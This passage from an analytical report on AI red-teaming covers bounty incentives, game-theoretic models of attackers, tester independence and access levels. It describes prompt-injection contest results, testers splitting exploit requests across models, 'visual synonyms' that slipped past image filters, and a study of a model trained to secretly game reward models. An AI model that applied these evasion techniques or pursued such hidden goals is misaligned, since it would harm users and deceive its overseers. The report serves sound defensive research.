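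Cutting the minor bounty below about $278 would also make the severe flaw the better choice. But the tester would then expect only $250 for the same effort, and might test someone else's product instead.

The $9,000 threshold is probably too low for most testers, because it is only right for those who care solely about average pay and trust the developer's reviewers. A tester with rent to pay may prefer a 90% chance of $500 to a 5% chance of a much larger sum. If a tester expects the reviewers to downgrade one severe flaw in three and pay $500 for it, the severe bounty must exceed $13,250.

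Google's programmes offer some evidence that testers respond to changes in rewards. In July 2024 the company raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important products and services from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months that began with it. Google received reports of three more top-tier flaws a month, and the number of flaws whose reports its reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Two Google programmes that kept their rewards the same saw no significant change.

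Some of this effort seems to have come from less valuable work, since the share of flaws in the second-lowest tier fell. Researchers already in the programme found more high-value flaws than before. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a few of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues think that many participants come across flaws while using Google's products and would report them for any reasonable sum, while a smaller group of professionals chooses work by how much it pays. If so, larger bounties mainly change what the professionals do.

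The study covers ordinary software flaws over a short period, and Wang and colleagues don't rule out that something else contributed to the increase. Organisers also have reason to be cautious because the average payment for flaws that reviewers rated high or critical more than tripled, while the number of such flaws rose by only 55%. The top reward tier depends on which product a flaw affects, whereas severity depends on what an attacker could do with it. Researchers seem to have moved more towards the targets with the highest posted rewards than towards the most damaging attacks.

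AI companies pay much more for severe flaws. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

A developer can use payments to make a tester search like a zero-sum attacker. Suppose the developer in the example pays 5% of what each flaw is worth to it, or $50 for the minor flaw and $10,000 for the severe one. The tester now expects $45 from one search and $500 from the other. At any fixed percentage, the tester ranks the two searches the same way as an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. The zero-sum model then describes the search correctly, even though the tester and the developer both gain from the report. Paying this way is difficult because the developer has to know what a flaw would cost before anyone has found it and convince testers that it will grade their reports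 honestly.

### Three players

In the earlier game about watching the chat box or web pages, the highest payoff the attacker could guarantee was also the lowest limit the developer could guarantee on the attacker's payoff. These two numbers are always equal, by the minimax theorem, when two players have opposite payoffs and each can choose at random among a finite number of options. The shared number is called the value of the game.

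With three players, the theorem no longer applies, even if the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose a report stops a thief from taking $200,000 from the developer, and the developer pays the tester $9,000. Compared with the outcome without the report, the thief loses $200,000, the developer gains $191,000 and the tester gains $9,000. These changes sum to zero, but the developer and the tester have a common interest in stopping the thief.

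The guarantee can fail even when every attacker wants the same thing. Suppose two attackers each hold half of an attack, so it works only if both use the same route on the same day. The developer can watch one route a day, and an attack through that route fails. The table shows the attackers' payoff, which is 1 for a success:

| | Developer watches the chat box | Developer watches web pages |
|---|---|---|
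| Both attackers use the chat box | 0 | 1 |
| Both attackers use web pages | 1 | 0 |
| The attackers use different routes | 0 | 0 |

Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, analyses the same game with three players who each turn a penny to heads or tails.

One attacker uses the chat box with probability *a* and the other, choosing independently, with probability *b*. They succeed with probability *ab* when the developer watches web pages and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) when it watches the chat box. A developer who knows *a* and *b* will watch whichever gives the attackers the smaller chance. The product of the two chances is *a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. The attackers can therefore guarantee themselves at most a 1/4 chance of success, which they achieve by each tossing a coin.

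The developer cannot guarantee to hold the attackers to a success rate of 1/4. However it divides its days, it leaves one of the routes unwatched at least half the time, and if both attackers use that route, they succeed at least half the time. The best it can guarantee is a rate of 1/2, which it achieves by watching each route on a random half of the days. The attackers' guarantee and the developer's guarantee now differ, so the game has no single value that a tester could estimate.

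The game also has several equilibria. If all three players choose by coin toss, the attackers succeed a quarter of the time and nobody can do better by changing alone. If both attackers always use the chat box and the developer always watches it, the attackers never succeed. Yet neither can gain by being the only one to switch to web pages, because the attack needs both of them. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) uses a game of this kind to show that the worst equilibrium for a team can be infinitely worse than the best one. A long period without successful attacks may therefore show only that the attackers have not yet changed their plans together.

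Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied what such a team should do. In their set-up, as Iimura (2024) restates it in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, the members have identical payoffs and can talk before the game but not during it, so each must randomise independently. They choose the combination of strategies with the highest guaranteed payoff, which is 1/4 in this game. Von Stengel and Koller proved that such a combination always exists and always forms part of an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium is better for the team.

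This equilibrium protects the developer less than an equilibrium in a two-player game would. No attacker can gain by changing strategy alone, but two attackers can gain by changing together. In the example, the developer watches each route half the time and expects the attackers to succeed a quarter of the time. If both attackers switch to the chat box, they succeed half the time.

They can get the same result without talking during the attack. Farina points out that a team needs only a shared signal, such as a common clock, to produce the same random choices. If the attackers use the signal to choose a route together each day and the developer cannot predict which one, they succeed half the time whatever the developer does. Because the team now acts as a single player, the minimax theorem applies again, and the value of the game is 1/2. Hostile users who follow the same forum could coordinate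 in a similar way, using each new post to choose which attack they all try.

The advantage of coordination grows quickly in games like this. If three attackers must all choose the one route out of ten that the developer has left open, they succeed one time in ten with a shared signal and one time in a thousand without it. But such games are extreme cases. Coordination helped much less in games that Basilico and colleagues generated at random, and in large games with two team members it raised the team's payoff by only about 15%. A developer should worry about coordination mainly when an attack needs several people or accounts to do matching things.

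Treating a group as one player also requires its members to want the same outcome. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) considers teams whose members value outcomes differently. Bounty hunters are more like these teams, since they may all want to break the system but also compete to report a flaw first.

### When the zero-sum model is still right

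The zero-sum model is the right one for a developer who wants a limit on the damage that hostile users could do, whatever their motives and however many of them there are. For each defence, the developer lists the possible attacks and finds the most damaging one, then picks the defence for which this worst case is least bad. Attackers' motives affect which attack they choose, but not how much damage the worst attack can do. If attackers may work together, the list has to include their joint attacks, as if one person controlled them all. In the game with two attackers, this gives a limit of 1/2, whether or not they coordinate.

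The worst-case defence ignores anything the developer knows about its attackers. In the earlier game with one attacker, it allows 30 successes in 100 attempts. Suppose the developer concludes that its attackers only use web pages, perhaps because they want the private data of people who visit those pages. It would then do better to watch web pages every day, which would cut the attackers' success rate to 20 in 100. But if it is wrong and they switch to the chat box, they will succeed 40 times in 100. The worst-case defence makes most sense when the developer knows little about who will attack, or when a wrong guess would do serious harm.

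## Choosing the testers and keeping them independent

To put an upper bound on the damage hostile users could do, an organiser needs testers who can find the worst attacks. No single team knows enough to find them all, so the organiser has to assemble a group. It makes sense to start with the claim the testing should support, which determines the skills the group needs.

### From the claim to the testers

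"This system is safe" is too vague to test. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant, available in English and Hindi, that reads its users' email and books their travel. Testers could try to refute the claim "A stranger who emails a user cannot make the assistant reveal that user's private data." The organiser can split this claim into smaller ones and ask who would be best placed to disprove each one.

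| Smaller claim | Skill or standpoint needed | Suitable tester |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of prompt injection fail | Experience of attacking similar assistants | Contracted security firm |
| Attacks through the booking tools fail | Knowledge of how the tools exchange data | In-house team |
| Attacks in Hindi fail as often as attacks in English | Fluency, and familiarity with local scams | Regional specialists or a university lab |
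| Attackers who keep trying for weeks fail | Many people with time and varied ideas | Bounty hunters or contest participants |
| The company has reported the results fairly | No stake in the product's success | Government institute or non-profit evaluator |

The organiser can also use the list to decide whom to leave out. A chemist was one of the most useful testers of GPT-4 but would add little here.

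Frontier Model Forum (2025) gives several reasons for bringing in outsiders, including adding expertise and confirming a developer's safety claims. These purposes call for different testers. For example, a Hindi speaker who supplies language knowledge the developer lacks can be paid by the developer without much harm to the result, but an evaluator who confirms the developer's safety claims needs to be independent of the developer.

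According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation, advises evaluators who are short of time and staff to work out first how the evaluation will inform a decision. For the email assistant, the decision might be whether to let it open messages from strangers at all.

### How OpenAI recruits and briefs outside testers

The most detailed public account of such a process is the 2024 paper by Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI. The company starts with threat modelling, which means working out who could cause harm with the system, how, and to whom. Staff consider where they expect the new model to be more capable, how people will probably use it, and which problems earlier models had. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and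 bias mattered more.

OpenAI then looks for testers who suit those areas. They may be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms, and the right mix can depend on profession, education, gender, age, location and language. Staff also decide which version of the system the testers will see.

The testers' instructions depend on the purpose of the testing. Testers looking for new risks often get open-ended instructions. In more structured testing, they may get fixed topics, a description of the attacker to imitate and a set format for reports. A typical report contains the prompt, the output, the type of problem, and a risk rating with the reasons for it.

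Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 revealed gaps in how it handled misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used some of the testers' prompts as seeds for automated tests that it can easily repeat on later versions. After a campaign, staff decide whether each finding violates an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

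OpenAI's own teams generally choose the first areas of testing, and they decide afterwards what counts as a violation, so the company has most of the control over both. Its employees have good reason to choose the first areas, since they have seen the early results and know what the model is supposed to do. Outsiders can add areas once they have joined, but OpenAI recruits them largely for areas already on its list. If nobody at the company thinks of a risk, the group may have no expert who would recognise it.

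Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge other limits. This kind of testing takes so much time and money that smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale. Findings go out of date as the system changes, and a new jailbreak can help attackers if it leaks. Testers may suffer psychological harm from thinking like an attacker and handling harmful material, so the paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. As models improve, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

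Ahmad and colleagues also warn that early access to a model can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. This complicates the choice of testers, because the people best able to judge a model are often those who would gain most from seeing it early.

### Four ways to be independent

A tester's independence depends on who pays, who sets the scope, who controls publication and who can end access. Suppose a university lab tests the email assistant. A public grant funds the work, the lab chooses its own attacks and publishes what it likes, and a contract guarantees its access for two years. Changing just one of these terms can compromise the lab's independence.

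If the company pays instead of the public, the testing lab keeps its contractual freedoms but has a reason not to annoy a sponsor that might fund its next project. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pool their money in an assessment fund, so that testers would not rely on payments from the company they were testing. The Frontier Model Forum would help start the fund, but the Forum is an association of developers, so testers would still depend on the industry as a whole.

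Suppose the lab still has its public grant, but the company only lets it test emails in English. The lab could publish accurate results for every test, and Hindi speakers would still learn nothing about their own risk. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence criticises the usual practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A company that has outsiders run its list of tests no longer grades itself, but it still decides what gets tested.

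Control of publication caused trouble in a recent assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR was studying how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic, which isn't red-teaming but raises the same issue. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks and METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

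Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It had also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Organisers should insist on a similar clause, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a report has been redacted.

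Redaction rights do not always have such a large effect. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what the report noted.

A testing lab may soften a harsh report if the company can end its access at any time, even if the company never threatens to do so. Public funding does not solve this. The British government pays for the UK AI Security Institute, but Anthropic could still decline to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Testers who use only the public product are harder to exclude, although a company can close their accounts unless it has promised a safe harbour.

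### Current arrangements

Microsoft launched its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. The company's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes one of the alliance's two parts, unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, with no set deliverables. Pistorius (2026) reports a gift of $25,000 to Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group.

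These gifts leave the labs free to choose their questions. Microsoft can't take the money back if it dislikes an answer, though a lab may hope for another gift. But $25,000 would probably pay one researcher for only part of a year. An unrestricted gift also doesn't oblige a lab to test any Microsoft product, so the gifts support independent research in general more than independent testing of Microsoft's products.

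The other part of the alliance is a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's red-teaming directly when its own staff lack knowledge of an attack, a language or a region. This resembles how OpenAI recruits experts. These specialists do not automatically have the freedom that comes with the university gifts, so anyone relying on their findings should ask what terms they work under.

**The US government.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for risks to national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, covering testing before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, access that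 few other outsiders get.

CAISI depends less on the companies' money than a contractor would, but it answers to politicians. It renegotiated its earlier agreements (with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, according to MeriTalk) to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, so it has to maintain good relations with the companies whose flaws it looks for. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, which helps with handling dangerous information but may keep some results from the public.

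Companies can also influence the testing methods. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it and NIST will jointly develop ways to test AI systems adversarially, including shared datasets and workflows. The government gains practical knowledge, and Microsoft gets a say in the design of tests that CAISI may later use on Microsoft's models.

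On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris on the safety of advanced AI. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers will support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A developer that already allows little outside testing could therefore argue that it is keeping its promise.

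In a separate passage, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards, overseen by national authorities and evaluated by independent third parties. This commitment is stronger, but the declaration does not specify who will choose or pay the evaluators, or what happens if a developer refuses them access. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make different testers' results easier to compare.

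Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government's list has nine of each. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Google's AI division has an agreement with CAISI, so the company's absence does not mean that it rejects outside testing.

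### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

A tester who is independent of the developer may still do careless work. In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) model a government that pays private auditors to check on AI companies but can't tell careful auditors from careless ones. Auditing is broader than red-teaming, but an organiser who hires outside testers has much the same problem.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 companies that are racing to develop a new AI capability. Skipping safety measures makes a company faster but risks a disaster. A careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a careless one never does, but careful work costs an auditor 1 unit of profit. Each company sees how careful its auditor is before deciding whether to be safe.

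The government can pay in two ways. Under "adversarial incentives", it pays an auditor a bounty for catching an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives", it pays for every company audited, but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. Suppose the payment is 1.2 units in both schemes, and companies behave safely only when their auditor is careful. The auditor then earns:

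| | Careful auditor (company is safe) | Careless auditor (company is unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial incentives | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentives | 0.2 | 0 |

If auditors are paid a bounty for catching unsafe companies, careful auditors deter companies from being unsafe, so they bear the cost of careful work and earn nothing. A bigger bounty would not help, because there would still be no unsafe companies to catch. With vigilant incentives, auditors earn more by being careful as long as the payment is greater than 1, the extra cost of careful work. The payment has to be larger if careless auditors sometimes catch unsafe companies too.

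Bova et al. then use evolutionary game theory to see which behaviour would spread. In their model, auditors and companies tend to copy peers who earn more, and rarely try something different. In the important cases, competition pushes companies to be unsafe although society would prefer them to be safe. Bounties then leave auditors careless and companies unsafe in the long run, while vigilant incentives make many auditors careful and reduce unsafe behaviour.

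They don't eliminate it. If companies routinely behave safely whoever audits them, a careless auditor earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2. Auditors then become careless, and unsafe companies can return. Mixing the two schemes is also risky. The benefit collapsed when bounties made up 20% of the incentives.

The model has some serious limits. Vigilant incentives work only if the government can find failures that the auditors missed, so it needs good monitoring of its own. Auditing was less effective with 10 AI companies than with 50, which matters because only a few companies build the most advanced systems. The model also leaves out regulatory capture, where a company secretly rewards its auditor for a favourable verdict. Where the risk of disaster is low, vigilant incentives can slow companies that society would prefer to move fast.

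The result does not mean that developers should stop paying bounties for flaws. Bova et al. note that companies offer bug bounties themselves and usually aren't punished for what testers find, so they have less reason to change their behaviour when a good tester arrives. The problem could return if a regulator started penalising companies based on bounty reports. A later section covers how much to pay testers and for what.

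### Is red-teaming just for show?

Some critics call red-teaming "security theater", a performance that reassures the public while companies release harmful technology. Gillespie and colleagues discuss this criticism and note that companies often advertise red-teaming when they launch a product. The public knows little about how the work is done, and much of what it knows comes from the companies' promotional material. A company could invite 50 experts, ignore their findings and still mention them in its press release.

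One reply is that companies have commercial reasons to take the work seriously. Gillespie and colleagues observe that business customers want chatbots that behave consistently and do not invent things, so a company that fixes these problems could win the market. This is convincing for failures that customers notice, but less so for rare, catastrophic misuse, where most victims may never have bought the product.

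Companies can also point to changes their testers prompted. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of an OpenAI image generator got past its filters against sexual content with "visual synonyms", which ask for something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Such examples show that red-teaming can lead to fixes, but because a company chooses which examples to publish, they can't show how often it ignores its testers.

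Public disagreement from an outside reviewer is better evidence that a company wants real scrutiny. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that wanted a review only for appearances would have little reason to give such a reviewer access a second time.

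Even honest criticism achieves little if the company can ignore it. Ahmad and colleagues partly accept this, writing that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold companies accountable for the risks that testers find. An organiser can start by asking the company to write down, before testing begins, which findings would delay the release or force a change, and by giving a copy to someone outside the company. If the company can't name any such finding, that round of testing will probably achieve little.

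## Matching testers' knowledge and access to those of real attackers

Skilled, independent testers can still give a misleading result if they know much more or much less than the people who will attack the system. Suppose the company with the email assistant hires an excellent security firm and gives it one account for one week. If the firm fails to extract any private data, the company has learned little about what a gang with a thousand accounts and a year could do. If the firm succeeds after reading the assistant's source code, it might have found an attack that the gang would never have found.

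### What attackers have and testers lack

An attacker needs only one success, so each extra attempt raises the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test in which Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, tried 1,804 prompt injections from those contests on the model. A single attempt worked 0.1% of the time, but an attacker with 15 attempts got through 1.0% of the time. For most models from other developers, the rate after 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%.

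Gray Swan also ran Shade, an automated attacker, against Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's probes for planted instructions switched on, its success rate fell to 2.05%, but it still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in nearly all of them. The successes must therefore have clustered in the weaker scenarios, and an attacker who learns which ones are weak can expect to do much better than the average.

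Indirect prompt injection also lets an attacker reach many people at once. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions sent to a thousand inboxes. If the email had an independent 0.1% chance of working in each inbox, the attacker could expect one success. But the assistants may share a model, so an email that works in one inbox will probably work in many others.

Unlike attackers, testers usually have a deadline. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can use existing tools to find obvious flaws, but they usually lack the time to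 design new methods or rerun tests that failed.

A developer can slow attackers down by banning their accounts, but a rich attacker can buy more. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. They collected Claude's answers from over 16 million exchanges to train their own models. They got access through resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

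By comparison, Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that tested Fable 5.1, sent about 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours. The comparison probably overstates what attackers can do, because many of the copying prompts looked harmless individually, while a stream of requests for attack code would attract attention sooner.

Attackers can also spread a task over several AI systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing, and Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) adds that they wanted to run the resulting automation on DeepSeek's model. OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted an actor Anthropic had flagged, which suggests that the actor used both companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again warned that attackers may use different models at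 different points in their work.

When Trajectory Labs red-teamed Fable 5.1, its testers had to reproduce exploits for publicly known software vulnerabilities. They never got a complete exploit using Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational and hid the target and overall aim from the model. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, each time because a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

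Anthropic plays this down, saying it expects less capable models to do about as well unaided. An organiser can check such a claim by giving the weaker model the same tasks without help. If the weaker model fails, the stronger system made a real contribution to the attack, even though all its answers followed its developer's rules. Testers whose contract lets them use only one system would miss this kind of attack.

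### What testers have and attackers lack

Testers often know things that would take an attacker months to discover. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to use indirect prompt injection to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the planted text made the agent take a specific harmful action and, usually, also hide it from the user.

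The contestants could see the whole conversation up to that point, the exact action they had to cause, and which tools the agent had used. A real attacker would rarely know any of this. But the contestants had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt an attack to the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks.

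Calling the contestants' success rates an "upper bound" seems too strong. The contestants knew more than real attackers, but the rates are averages over people of very different skill, and a few skilled contestants disproportionately influenced the results. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet contestants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against each model also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successes.

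The success rate also depends on whether practice attempts are counted. Contestants could watch how an agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attacks they submitted. An attacker who rehearses on their own copy of a product and sends the victim only what worked may succeed more than 3.2% of the time.

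Practice on the exact target makes a large difference. In Gray Swan's fixed set of contest attacks, only 0.3% of coding attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, even when the attacker had 15 attempts. Shade, which had trained on its 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, succeeded in 9.26% of single attempts. The two tests used different scenarios, which may explain some of the gap.

Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and because repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This argument is good for an assistant that runs only inside a bank, but weaker for a popular coding assistant, which anyone can install and practise on without touching a victim's machine.

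Testers also don't bribe employees or steal real customers' data, and they usually have to accept the developer's conditions. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. In about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on the contest attacks, the classifiers passed the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The results show what users would experience, but they are weaker evidence of how Fable 5.1 itself would behave if someone got past the classifiers.

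### Which access stands in for which attacker

An organiser can choose access by asking which attacker the tester is supposed to represent.

| What the tester gets | Attacker it stands in for | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account on the public product | A casual user | What a more persistent attacker would find |
| Many accounts, and a promise not to block them | An organised group that replaces banned accounts | Whether bans would have stopped the group |
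| Details of the conversation, tools and filters | Someone who has studied the product for months or has inside help | Whether a real attacker would learn the same details |
| The model without refusals or filters | Someone who has already got past the safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to get past |
| The model's weights | A thief who has stolen them, or anyone at all if the weights are public | Whether the public product has the same flaw |

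Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run and retrain the model. Some access that looks privileged is sold to customers. For instance, Microsoft's Azure cloud service has let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, which means training it further on their own examples. A tester who fine-tunes such a model has the same access as a paying customer.

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access. Level 1 is black-box access, where testers send inputs and see outputs. Level 2 adds grey-box access, such as fine-tuning and seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Level 3 is white-box access, where testers can examine the model's internal workings and retrain it however they choose. Charnock and colleagues suggest level 1 for minor updates, level 2 for large jumps in capability, and level 3 when a decision to release a far more capable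 model depends on the result.

These levels describe how thoroughly someone can examine a model, and a higher level doesn't necessarily make a tester more like an attacker. Even level 1 includes a version trained without refusals and the option to turn off the filters, and ordinary users have neither. A company could therefore give outsiders level 3 access and still learn nothing about whether its account bans work.

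Timing creates a similar problem. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testing an early version without safeguards can reveal the model's basic risks and help OpenAI plan further training. But such versions are harder to use and often less capable than the finished model. Versions closer to release include more of the safeguards but may still lack monitoring and account bans. Only the released product has the full set of safeguards, and by then hostile users have access to it too. An organiser who wants to know about both the model and its defences needs to test before and after release.

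### When testers should have more access than any attacker

Inside knowledge can partly make up for a shortage of time. A tester who can see how the filters score each message may find a gap in days that an outsider would need months to find by trial and error. Anthropic uses the same idea in an internal test, where an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the system, gets feedback when the safeguards block it, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Nobody has measured how many days of outside work a day of inside access replaces, so an organiser can only guess at the number.

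Extra access also helps testers explain why an attack failed. If a model gives a useless answer to a question about making a toxin, it may lack the information, or its safeguards may be blocking a better answer. Testing a version that doesn't refuse can show which. If the model lacks the information, a later jailbreak will do little harm. Otherwise, only the safeguards prevent it from giving a useful answer.

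Rare failures are another reason to give testers more than black-box access. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a black-box tester needs about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. This only works for wordings the tester has thought of, and the model may give the same information in many other ways.

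Some flaws barely show in ordinary use. A backdoor, for example, makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. According to Charnock and colleagues, black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, and white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour in open models that ordinary questioning missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

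Deeper access carries risks. Testers can work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities, and the more they know about the filters, the more damage a leak would do. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, using temporary accounts and logging what testers do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both already given government testers inside information about their safeguards. Testers also need time to use extra access, so a company that offers a week of testing gains little by handing over a thousand pages of documents.

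### A blind audit with different levels of access

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment comparing levels of access. They trained a language model to secretly aim for high scores from reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for the user. They gave the model documents describing invented quirks of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them.

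Four teams who knew nothing about the model's secret aim had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not discover it.

The successful teams' methods included attacks on the model's behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can often interpret.

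The result suggests that deep access helps, but the experiment had only four teams. If access made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that the one team to fail was the team without the weights and data. That team's members may also have been less skilled. Since the three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, their success doesn't show which mattered more.

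Access to the training data may have helped more than it usually would. The model had learned about the graders' quirks from documents that described them in plain language, so a team with the data could find those documents by searching. A real model might pick up a bad goal gradually from millions of examples that never mention it, and a search of its training data might then find nothing.

The audit's task also differed from most red-teaming, because the teams had to discover the model's hidden aim, while a hostile user usually wants an answer or someone's password. A team with only API access could fail at the audit and still be excellent at getting those. For the email assistant, the experiment is a good reason to give some testers inside access if the company worries about hidden aims or backdoors, but not a reason to stop testing the public product from the outside.

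### Planning for several kinds of attacker

So far, each tester has stood in for one kind of attacker. A developer faces several kinds at once and has to divide its defences between them. Game theorists model this as a Bayesian Stackelberg game.

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and responds. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) describes using these games to plan guard patrols and catch poachers. A poacher can learn how often rangers visit each part of a park, but not where they will be today. Similarly, an attacker can estimate how often a filter blocks each kind of attack without knowing whether it will block the next one.

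The Bayesian version adds attacker types. A type is a kind of attacker with its own aims and abilities, and the developer assigns each type θ a probability *p*(θ). The developer then chooses its protection *x* to minimise its expected loss:

min over *x* of the sum over all types θ of *p*(θ) × *L*(θ, *x*, *a*(θ, *x*))

Here *a*(θ, *x*) is the best response of an attacker of type θ, meaning the attack that gains the attacker the most against protection *x*. *L* is the developer's expected loss from that attack.

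Consider a developer whose protection blocks a share *x* of attacks through the chat box and a share 1 − *x* of attacks hidden in documents. More protection for one means less for the other. The numbers are invented:

| Attacker type | Share of attackers | Gain from a chat success | Gain from a document success | Developer's loss per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 90% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Skilled | 10% | 2 | 10 | 50 |

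A chat attack succeeds with probability 1 − *x* and a document attack with probability *x*. Casual attackers expect 4(1 − *x*) from chat and 2*x* from documents, so they prefer chat until *x* reaches 2/3. Skilled attackers expect 2(1 − *x*) from chat and 10*x* from documents, so they switch to documents once *x* passes 1/6.

The developer's expected loss per attack has three parts:

- If *x* is below 1/6, everyone uses chat, and the loss is 0.9(1 − *x*) + 5(1 − *x*) = 5.9(1 − *x*).
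- If *x* is between 1/6 and 2/3, casual attackers use chat and skilled ones use documents. The loss is 0.9(1 − *x*) + 5*x* = 0.9 + 4.1*x*.
- If *x* is above 2/3, everyone uses documents, and the loss is 5.9*x*.
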